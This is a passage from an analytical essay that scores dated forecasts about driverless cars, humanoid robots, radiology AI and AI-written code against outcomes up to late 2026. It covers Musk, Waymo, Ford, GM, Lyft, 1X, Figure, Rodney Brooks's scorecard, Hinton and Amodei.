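Musk missed 28 of the 37 deadlines. Three predictions came true, three came partly true and three are due at the end of December 2026. Excluding those due in December, he missed 82%. The pending three will almost certainly fail too. In November 2026 Tesla's taxis ran without a supervisor in eight metropolitan areas, not dozens of cities. The company had 1,958 driverless vehicles on the Texas register on 4 December, not millions, and in October it said that owners would be able to add their own cars in 2027.

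All three successful predictions were about narrow events that Tesla could schedule. Two concern the start of Cybercab production. The third covers the opening day of the Austin service, when Tesla invited the passengers, and one trip of about 15 miles from the factory to a buyer's home. An executive who forecasts a launch date is predicting the company's own schedule, and can scale back the product to meet it. Tesla did this in Austin, where the service opened in the promised month but with a monitor in the front passenger seat who could stop the car.

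Most of the 28 missed predictions restate one belief, that Tesla was a year or two from a car that needs no supervision. If that belief was wrong, those predictions would all fail, so the 28 misses amount to fewer than 28 separate pieces of evidence. The list may also leave out routine predictions that came true, such as release dates for minor software updates.

Musk's first predicted date for a car that lets its owner sleep was his least inaccurate. In October 2014 he predicted 2023, about nine years away. By December 2015 he was predicting complete autonomy in about two years, and at least once each year from 2019 to 2023, he predicted it by the end of that year.

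### Expressions of certainty

Eight of the statements contain "confident", "confidently", "certain" or "for sure". Six failed, one came partly true (highway driving in 2015) and one is pending. The failures include Musk's February 2019 promise, which he called "not a question mark", and the million robotaxis he promised "for sure" for 2020.

None of the three successful predictions used such words. Musk announced the Austin opening "tentatively" and warned that the date could move. When he predicted Cybercab production in 2026, he added that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames". But he also hedged a prediction that failed. In July 2023 he predicted that a car would drive better than a human by the end of the year, adding that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

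If Musk's "confident" meant a probability of only 70%, the chance of six independent predictions all failing would be less than one in a thousand. His predictions depended on one another, so that figure overstates the evidence against him. Their failure still shows that listeners should not have raised their estimates because he sounded sure.

### Google, Ford, General Motors and Lyft

On 25 September 2012, the day the governor of California signed a law on testing driverless cars at Google's headquarters, Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave two forecasts. Mountain View Voice (2012) quotes him as saying that "you can count on one hand" the years before people would be able to experience the technology, which implies at most five years. *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reports that he expected autonomous vehicles to be commercially available within a decade.

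Chris Urmson, who directed Google's driverless car project, said in a 2015 TED talk that his 11-year-old son was due to take his driving test in four and a half years, and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (MyJoyOnline). In October of that year, when journalists asked when people would be able to buy such a car, he indicated about four years (Fortune, 2015). That answer is closer to a forecast than the TED remark, which described a goal that a manager may make ambitious to hurry the team along.

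Ford's promise was more exact. On 16 August 2016 its chief executive, Mark Fields, said that the company would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, first for ride-hailing and later for private buyers (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Ford also specified level 4 automation and high volumes (ITS International, 2016), and left only "high volumes" undefined. It had no such car on the road in 2021 and still had none in December 2026. In 2022 it shut down Argo AI, the company it had been funding to develop the technology.

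General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise missed that date and first charged for driverless rides in June 2022, in San Francisco. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Before that, GM had planned a network of autonomous cars with Lyft. John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder, wrote in September 2016 that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides across the country within five years (Zimmer, in *Lyft Co-Founder*). He also predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025 (Fortune, 2016). Both predictions failed, as human drivers still provide most Lyft rides and Americans in big cities still own cars.

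Other people in the industry were more careful. Fortune reported in 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. They were right about a car that anyone could buy, but driverless taxis arrived only five years later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose yearly scorecard is covered with the predictions about robots, also gave much later dates than Musk.

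### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and in 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. In October 2020 Waymo opened its service in part of the Phoenix area to the general public with no safety driver. Lex Fridman, interviewing Waymo's then chief technology officer, Dmitri Dolgov, on his podcast, described publicly accessible cars carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The project had taken about eleven years to produce a service for one area, and the service grew later.

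By late October 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026). Hong (*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026) reports that Waymo carried passengers in 15 American cities, with 15 more planned, and had provided 15 million rides in 2025. From 14 October 2026 anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and call a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

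Waymo is still far from profitable. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though the division also includes other businesses. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

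Waymo has also made a dated promise that it is about to break. In December 2025, Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the figure in February, this time for paid rides in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week that month and reported more than 500,000 in October. To reach a million, it would have to double its weekly rides in under three months, after taking eight months to increase them by about a quarter. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a median estimate of 650,000 for the figure that Alphabet will report for the last quarter. Waymo solved the technical problem years ago, so its error is about how fast it can deploy the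 service by adding cars, cities and customers.

Tesla's service is newer and much smaller. It began in Austin in June 2025 with monitors in the cars, and in January 2026 some cars began carrying passengers without a monitor. By November it covered Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla taxi still had a safety driver. The company announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total includes supervised miles. An October figure for unsupervised miles was 3.3 million, about 1% of Waymo's distance.

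The fleet is growing fast from that low base. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported 420 autonomous Teslas on the Texas register in early September, 45 of them Cybercabs. Three months later the register had more than four times as many, most of them Cybercabs. The register lists the cars Tesla is allowed to run, but some may be parked, so the count doesn't measure how much Tesla uses them.

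### Strict and lenient scores

Under strict scoring, a prediction comes true only when everything its words imply has happened, such as a private car that drives itself anywhere, a million self-driving taxis, or self-driving cars providing most of Lyft's rides. Under lenient scoring, it comes true when the speaker's own company first sells rides to the public in at least one area with no employee in the car. Waymo did that in October 2020, Cruise in June 2022 and Tesla in January 2026. If a barrier had not fallen by 5 December 2026, the table gives the lowest lateness ratio still possible.

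| Promise | Strict ratio | Lenient ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, Sep 2012: public can use it within five years | At least 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Brin, Sep 2012: commercially available within ten years | At least 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Musk, Oct 2014: sleep until the destination, by 2023 | At least 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Urmson, Oct 2015: on sale in about four years | At least 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Musk, Dec 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | At least 5.5 | 5.0 |
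| Ford, Aug 2016: level 4 ride-hailing car in 2021 | At least 1.9 | At least 1.9 |
| Zimmer, Sep 2016: most Lyft rides within five years | At least 2.0 | At least 2.0 |
| GM, Nov 2017: taxis at scale in 2019 | At least 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Musk, Feb 2019: no interventions by the end of 2019 | At least 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Musk, Apr 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | At least 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Musk, Jan 2025: unsupervised Austin service in June | 2.4 | 0.9, if a monitor may ride along |

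Under the strict reading, every ratio is above 1, so every promise was too optimistic. Under the lenient reading, two promises were kept, Brin's ten-year forecast and Musk's Austin launch, and several others were near misses. The choice of reading matters a great deal for Google, because it built exactly the limited service that counts under the lenient one. It barely matters for most of Musk's promises, because Tesla took much longer than he predicted to offer even that.

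Ford's score depends on whether other companies' success counts. A prediction in August 2016 that some company would be running level 4 taxis by the end of 2021 would have been right, with a ratio of 0.8. Ford was roughly right about when the technology would arrive but wrong about its own role. A prediction about a single company can also fail because that company falls behind or gives up while its rivals continue.

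Short deadlines inflate the ratios. Musk's February 2019 forecast, which allowed ten months, has a higher ratio than his December 2015 forecast, which allowed two years and missed by more. Comparisons between Musk and Google are safer when the forecasts covered similar periods. For example, in October 2015 Musk made a three-year forecast, with a lenient ratio of 3.4, and Google's Urmson made a four-year forecast, with a lenient ratio of 1.3.

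### Why the dates slipped

Most driving is easy, but a car can do without a human only if it can handle the rare dangerous moments. On the day of his forecast, Brin said that Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a driver having to step in to prevent danger, and that this was "not good enough". If a car needed help at random, once every 50,000 miles on average, it could complete an impressive 2,800-mile demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without help about 95% of the time. A fleet of such cars covering a million miles would still need help about twenty times.

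Early demonstrations of driverless cars mislead forecasters, much as the prepared sentences in the 1954 demonstration misled those who forecast machine translation. The faults that remain after a demonstration are so rare that engineers need millions of miles of driving to find them. According to Kothari, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and about one more year to drive the next 10 million.

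In 2017 Musk said that nobody could sleep comfortably in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips, and in the same answer he predicted that drivers would be able to sleep in about two years. He recognized that rare events were hard to handle but misjudged how long that would take. Tesla's reliability was still in question when its taxis first ran without monitors. In January 2026 the news site Electrek estimated from federal crash reports and Tesla's stated mileage that the fleet crashed about once every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles, or perhaps once every 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included. The estimate is rough because the fleet was small and the two kinds of crash are hard to compare, but it gives little support to the promise of a car better than a human by 2021.

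Musk often warned that regulators could delay driverless cars. He allowed an extra year for their approval in 2016, called it "the big unknown" in 2020, and made his 2025 forecast for half the population subject to it. Regulation does affect how widely a service spreads. Mawakana said progress would be much slower in cities and states without rules for robotaxis, and Kothari notes that most of Tesla's taxis operate in Texas and Florida, where the restrictions are lighter.

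Regulation explains much less about when driverless cars first arrived. Tesla could have launched in Texas years earlier if its cars had been ready, and when it did launch there, it put its own human monitors in them. California is stricter, yet Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026. Several of Musk's predictions were only about what the car could do, including the one from February 2019, in which he set aside the question of regulatory approval, and these failed for technical reasons.

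Companies also gain from promising early dates, which attract customers, investors, engineers and press coverage. Missing a date does little harm if a new one replaces it. The Drive's *Most Lyft Trips Will Be in Self-Driving Cars by 2021, Co-Founder Says* points out that Lyft published its five-year forecast after its rival Uber had dominated the news for weeks with a trial of self-driving cars in Pittsburgh. Tesla had sold Full Self-Driving to customers before the software could do what its name describes. Google had no car to sell in 2012, and Brin said it had no plans to make one. His forecasts were closer than Musk's, which fits the idea that incentives matter. But Google also had the most advanced cars at the time, so its engineers may have known more, and there are too few speakers to separate the two explanations. The record also doesn't show whether Musk believed his dates.

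Companies have faced few legal penalties for such promises, even those specific enough to check. In February 2023 Tesla investors sued, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud by misleading them about when the cars would drive themselves. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for investors to rely on. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could refile. "Puffery" fits a remark such as "autonomous driving is basically solved" better than it fits a promise of over a million robotaxis in 2020, which has a number and a date.

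## Predictions about robots and Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

Companies that build humanoid robots, machines with roughly the shape of a person, have begun to promise dates much as carmakers did. Tesla is developing Optimus to work in factories first. 1X, a Norwegian company, and Figure, an American start-up, want their robots to do housework. Few of these companies' deadlines have passed, so the longest record of dated forecasts about robots comes from a sceptic, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run a research group at MIT. He published a set of predictions in January 2018 and has graded it every year since.

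### What Tesla, 1X and Figure promised

In January 2025 Musk predicted that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he admitted that none had been doing useful work in a factory (尝鲜派, 2026, *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*). Production on a high-volume line began only in the autumn of 2026, at the factory in Fremont, California. In October Musk said that the line would need at least another year to reach its intended rate of about 20,000 robots a week, and that other companies would start receiving robots around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). On 3 December he told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics, 2026, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*), but did not say how many robots that meant (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built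 at Scale by Late 2027*).

Tesla doesn't publish how many Optimus robots it has made. Its report for the third quarter of 2026 gave no figures for output, orders or sales and left the space for Optimus capacity blank, as 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. But Tesla had almost certainly not made 10,000, because in October Musk was still talking about a plan to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that would practise tasks and generate training data. His January 2025 forecast therefore has a lateness ratio of at least 2.

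1X opened orders for its household robot, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It called NEO the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot", according to Merritt's (2025) *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, and promised the first deliveries to homes in 2026. The blog Robots in Life lists 1X's production targets as thousands of robots in 2025, tens of thousands in 2026 and millions by 2028, and puts the number shipped by early 2026 at about 20. That count is shaky, but according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the company promised its first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026, so any earlier robots must have gone to someone other than private customers. 1X also agreed in December 2025 to supply up to 10,000 robots to companies owned by EQT, a Swedish investment firm, but that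 figure is a maximum, and even a handful would be consistent with the deal.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in February 2025 that the company would begin early tests of its robots in homes that year. That promise is easy to keep, since testing one robot in one employee's home would be enough.

| Promise | Promised for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: 10,000 Optimus robots | End of 2025 | Missed; early production, output undisclosed |
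| Tesla: third version of Optimus unveiled | Early 2026 | Missed |
| Tesla: Optimus delivered to other companies | About the end of 2027 | Pending |
| Figure: first tests in homes | 2025 | Hard for outsiders to check |
| 1X: thousands of robots | 2025 | Missed; about 20 shipped by early 2026 |
| 1X: NEO in customers' homes | 2026 | No confirmed delivery |
| 1X: tens of thousands of robots | 2026 | Almost certain to fail |
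| 1X: millions of robots | 2028 | Pending |

Some people in the industry are more cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which several founders at an industry event tried to calm expectations. One of them compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. The table covers only companies that named dates, so it leaves out the most cautious ones.

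### Demonstrations, remote control and unaided work

A video of a robot loading a dishwasher may show a rehearsed routine, a person controlling the robot remotely, or the robot doing the job unaided, and viewers often can't tell which. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three had one, all from Figure. One had a partial label, five had none, and the checkers could not read the captions of the last, from 1X. These labels are only the makers' own claims. Musk complained in October that many humanoid demonstrations run scripts that would not work in the real world, and promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.

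Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with 1X's NEO robot in 2025. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge, but a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). When the hosts of a New York Times podcast tried NEO, it lost its balance and could not pick an object up off the floor.

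1X says openly that owners book a session for a chore the robot hasn't learned, an employee does the chore through the robot, and the recording becomes training data. According to The Robot Report, NEO should at first open doors, fetch things and turn off lights on its own. By July 2026 the robot had new hands that could sense touch, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

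1X could therefore keep its promise to put NEO in homes in 2026 even if a stranger operates the robot for most of the housework. Unlike Waymo, 1X is selling its product before it can do the work on its own, partly because the company needs data from real homes to develop that ability.

Partly humanlike robots were already working unaided in factories in the 2010s. Rethink Robotics, a company Brooks founded, delivered thousands of machines with a humanlike upper body and no legs between 2012 and 2018. One of them had logged 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory when it shut down in late 2025. On a loose reading of "humanoid", the forecast that humanoids will work in factories came true more than a decade ago.

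### How Brooks's scorecard works

Brooks has worked in AI since 1976. He co-founded iRobot, which makes cleaning robots, and his current company, Robust.AI, sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories. So he knows the engineering well, but he also sells an alternative to the humanoid robots he is skeptical of.

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published three tables of dated forecasts, on self-driving cars, on robotics and AI, and on human spaceflight. He promised to review them every 1 January until 2050, when he will be 95. Each forecast has a code, which he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). "NET 2030" ("no earlier than 2030") means the event will not happen before 2030, "BY 2030" means it will have happened by then, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050. Some forecasts give a window, with both a NET and a BY date.

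As each predicted date arrives, Brooks colour-codes it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing the original wording. In January 2025 he added another grade, "hemming and hawing", for when something resembling the predicted event has arrived early but falls short of what people had promised.

A NET date fails only if the event comes early, and a BY date fails only if it comes late. Somebody who wrote "NET 2100" beside every barrier could look right for decades while telling readers very little. Most of Brooks's dates are NET dates, and he gives no probabilities, so neither the lateness ratio nor the Brier score fits them well. The table gives a selection, and the outcomes for robots are based on his own judgement in 2026.

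| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Waymo, Phoenix area, October 2020, if remote help and suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | NET 2025 | Held; Waymo was in three at the start of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Brooks has already called it correct |
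| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo, San Francisco, by the end of 2024, if remote help counts |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city has |
| "Next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, 2023, on Brooks's reading |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab NET 2023, in use 2025 | Late, in Brooks's judgement |
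| Robot carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Lab NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Robot finds its way around almost any US home | Lab NET 2026, products NET 2030 and 2035 | No demonstration |
| Robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Pending |

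### What changes if Waymo counts

Brooks does not accept that Waymo's taxis are driverless in the sense he meant in 2018. The cars can request instructions from remote staff, and Waymo pays gig workers to do small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a stop sign but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that using remote staff weakens the main economic reason for removing the driver.

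A critic can reply that the staff advise the cars but do not steer them, and that passengers get the service described in the NET 2032 forecast. Brooks noted beside that forecast in 2018 that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already do this. Customers would side with the critic because they care whether an empty car will take them across town, but engineers asking whether the car can always manage alone would side with Brooks.

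Counting Waymo changes few of the grades. The ten-city forecast still holds and the fifty-city one probably will, but the NET 2032 forecast fails by eight years. Brooks conceded in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He had allowed at least 14 years and it took less than seven, for a lateness ratio below 0.5. General Motors' promise of taxis at scale in 2019 was off by about the same proportion, in the opposite direction. If Waymo's 2020 service in the Phoenix suburbs counts as service in a major city, the ratio falls to about 0.2, and the NET 2021 forecast also fails, by three months.

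Brooks is equally strict with car executives. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions they had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled, though some might pass if a service like Waymo's were enough.

Brooks partly relaxed his rule in the summer of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven forecasts before their dates, including the fifty-city one, and counted Waymo-style services for that forecast. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year, so it would still have needed to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo had reached 15 cities by October, which leaves him less margin than he thought, but it still looks unlikely to more than triple that number in 14 months. He has not applied the relaxed rule to the NET 2032 forecast, which would fail under it.

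Brooks was also generous in scoring his prediction of a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning". He counts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though he writes that they are built from the same kind of network with many more layers. They would not count if he read "beyond deep learning" as strictly as he reads "driverless". He was harder on himself about his forecast of conversational agents in use by 2025, which he marked as too optimistic although chatbots that could draw on a user's earlier conversations were on sale by then. Unlike Simon, who declared his vaguest forecasts fulfilled, Brooks prints the original wording beside each verdict, so readers can judge for themselves.

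### Was he "a little too optimistic"?

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his forecasts had "held up pretty well" but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He found this ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist.

Taken literally, a NET ("no earlier than") date cannot be too optimistic. A date of NET 2026 for a robot that can find its way around a cluttered home is correct even if no robot can do so in 2026. Yet Brooks wrote in the summer of 2026 that his NET 2030 and NET 2035 dates for home robots going on sale were "in real danger", because nobody had shown such a robot even in a laboratory. That makes sense only if he thinks of the dates as roughly when he expected the robots. If so, he was too optimistic about every robot in the table whose date has arrived or is close.

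Brooks's few forecasts that something would happen by a given date support his view that technology arrives later than people expect, because even he seems to have been too optimistic. He says he missed his 2025 date for conversational agents, and he thinks his forecast that a city area would be closed to human drivers by 2031 is in grave danger. He also expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies that could have flown them has paused its programme for two years.

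Driverless taxis are the exception, because if Waymo counts, Brooks was far too pessimistic about them, while he was somewhat too optimistic about robots. His overall verdict therefore averages two opposite errors. He made both sets of forecasts on the same day, so the contrast probably reflects a difference between the tasks. A car has three main controls, for steering, engine torque and braking, while a humanoid has to balance on two legs and coordinate about 80 joints. A car also succeeds mostly by not touching anything, whereas a household robot has to grip, push and lift things it has never handled.

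### Robot hands until 2036

Brooks added five forecasts in March 2025, all running to 1 January 2036, in a blog post, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. The one on humanoids begins, "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." Brooks also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to stand near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system.

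Brooks argues that companies are training robot hands on the wrong data, mostly images, and that their methods leave out the forces and inertia a hand has to control. He also argues that two-legged robots are a safety risk because they need power to balance. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on whoever is next to it. Lighter robots do less damage, and 1X made NEO weigh only 30 kg so that it would be safer around children and pets. Brooks replies that a robot that light can't carry much or hold up an elderly person who stumbles.

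So far the evidence on hands supports Brooks. In October 2026 a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts of the hardware, and Musk agreed that it was the main issue. Robot fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and survive constant wear, and unlike skin they don't heal. Some of Brooks's other complaints were too sweeping. He wrote in January 2026 that humanoids' batteries last minutes and that the robots cannot recharge themselves, but 1X says its NEO humanoid runs for four hours and goes to the socket on its own.

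Brooks's new forecast, that robot hands will still be "pathetic" in 2036, would be hard to prove wrong. The word has no threshold, Brooks will be the judge, and he has said that hands may improve markedly by then and still be pathetic. His 2018 forecast that dexterous hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040 is easier to check because it has an end date.

### Why robot forecasts are hard to resolve

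A prediction that a robot will unload the dishwasher usually leaves open which dishes, whose kitchen and how many breakages are allowed. Suppose a robot handles each item correctly 99% of the time and a load has 40 items. It will finish about two loads in three without a mistake, so its makers could easily film a perfect run. But a household that ran the dishwasher every day would see a dropped or misplaced item every two or three days. Hardly any forecasters state what failure rate would still count as being able to unload the dishwasher.

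Whether a prediction about home robots has come true depends just as much on the choice of home. Brooks, whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, compares the homes in humanoid videos to film sets, with wide clear walkways and no people in the way. His own forecast is more specific, naming steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture, but he doesn't specify how many homes the robot must manage. Surveys of researchers have avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about a single described task, such as folding laundry.

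Robots must also be durable. One that works well for a day may be worn out in a month, and Musk listed this among the problems Tesla still had to solve. He has most recently given a date for a "useful" Optimus "at scale" without defining either term. Tesla will make the robot, be its first user, and probably judge whether it meets that description.

Sceptics' predictions have the same gaps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that domestic humanoids such as Optimus and Figure's would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. That fits Optimus, which no outside customer had received by December, but "very little" could also have described several thousand robots. By his own count, 16 of Marcus's 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true.

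The meaning of "humanoid" may change before the deadlines arrive. Brooks expects companies to replace legs with wheels and five-fingered hands with two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and still call the machines humanoids, much as "self-driving car" came to mean a taxi with remote support. Forecasts of millions of humanoids could then come true with machines that the forecasters did not have in mind. One of Brooks's own forecasts is also open to interpretation. He predicts that no robot will seem "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" before 2048, but he gives no test for any of these qualities.

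## Predictions about radiology, programming and AI research

Forecasts about professional work are harder to score than a forecast about a chess match, because a profession involves many tasks and AI can overtake people at one of them without being able to do the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026.

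### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton made his prediction at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has already run over the edge of the cliff. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" that in five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists". (Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples.) He added that "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other leading researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and that nobody challenged him.

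Later writers have described the prediction as bolder than it was. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes it as a claim that AI would do everything radiologists can do within five years. In 2024 a second-year medical resident wrote in The New Republic that Hinton had predicted the resident's job would be obsolete by then. The *Geoffrey Hinton* entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, gives 2021 as the predicted date and leaves out his remark about ten years.

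Hinton didn't specify in his prediction what AI would do better than radiologists. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. This is plausible because he argued in 2016 that deep learning could get far more experience than a person, and that experience would come from millions of images. But he gave this explanation four years after his first deadline, and his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if he thought that reading images was most of the job. Gans also separates the prediction from the advice, and they need separate scores.

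**Reading scans.** A scorer still has to choose which scans, which radiologists and what conditions count. The most lenient choice is a single kind of scan in a laboratory test. In January 2020 Google researchers published a comparison in *Nature* in which their system was better than each of six American radiologists at picking out cancers from 500 old mammograms. That was a little over three years after Hinton spoke, for a lateness ratio of about 0.6, so by this standard he was slightly too pessimistic.

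The mammogram test covered only whether each patient had breast cancer, but a radiologist reading a chest scan has to notice anything wrong, including problems the referring doctor never thought of. Hinton evidently meant something broader than mammograms, because in May 2025 he said he had been wrong about the timing, though not the direction. That was eight and a half years after his prediction, so by his own account the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 1.7 for the five-year date. About eighteen months of his ten-year allowance remained.

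The best evidence from real clinics concerns radiologists working with AI. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the riskiest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that the radiologists using the software detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. A human still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show how well the software would have done alone. The results fit Hinton's revised forecast better than his original one. He now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images. He told the New York Times that this will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

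Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists implied that hospitals would not need the people who began training in 2016. This prediction was wrong, even on a lenient reading. In the United States, a radiologist needs four years of medical school and usually five more of hospital training, so those people qualified around 2025, when the profession was short of staff. American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, 4% more than in 2024, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Boys Who Cried AI reports that the number of practising radiologists in the country has also grown.

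Hinton also needed to be more certain of his advice than of his forecast. If medical schools had followed the advice, they would have needed nine years to make up the shortage, whereas if they had trained too many radiologists, some doctors would have had to change speciality. The training takes about as long as the five to ten years he predicted, so even by his estimate a student starting in 2016 might have qualified before the machines were ready.

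The claim about reading scans could come partly true without the advice being right, because radiologists do more than read scans. A commenter on the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* points out that they also perform image-guided procedures such as embolisation, which blocks a blood vessel. The commenter exaggerates in saying that radiology is mostly this, but such procedures are much harder to automate. Faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. The post proposes a strict test of the prediction: by November 2026, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement to have a doctor. The profession is still short of people, and nothing suggests that hospitals were close to replacing radiologists. On this test, the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 2 for the five-year prediction, and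 the ten-year limit has now passed too.

### Amodei on code

Asked about jobs on 10 March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). His deadlines were 10 June to 10 September 2025 for the 90%, and 10 March 2026 for nearly all code.

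Amodei said that a person would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether it was secure. While people still did those tasks, he expected AI to make programmers more productive, and he did not predict that they would be out of work by September. He thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" too, but he gave no date.

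He also attached no probability to the 90%. Earlier in the same conversation he had been more careful about a larger claim, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. That makes it one of the few executive forecasts that can eventually be given a Brier score. If it fails, the penalty will be between 0.49 and 0.64.

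His 90% looks precise, but he did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

In October 2025, about a month after the later deadline, Amodei said at a Salesforce conference that AI was already writing 90% of the code inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, as he had predicted. Around the same time, Alphabet, Google's parent, was telling investors that AI generated about half of its code. DX, which measures the productivity of software teams, estimated late in 2025 that AI had written about 22% of the code that its customers' developers were adding to their products.

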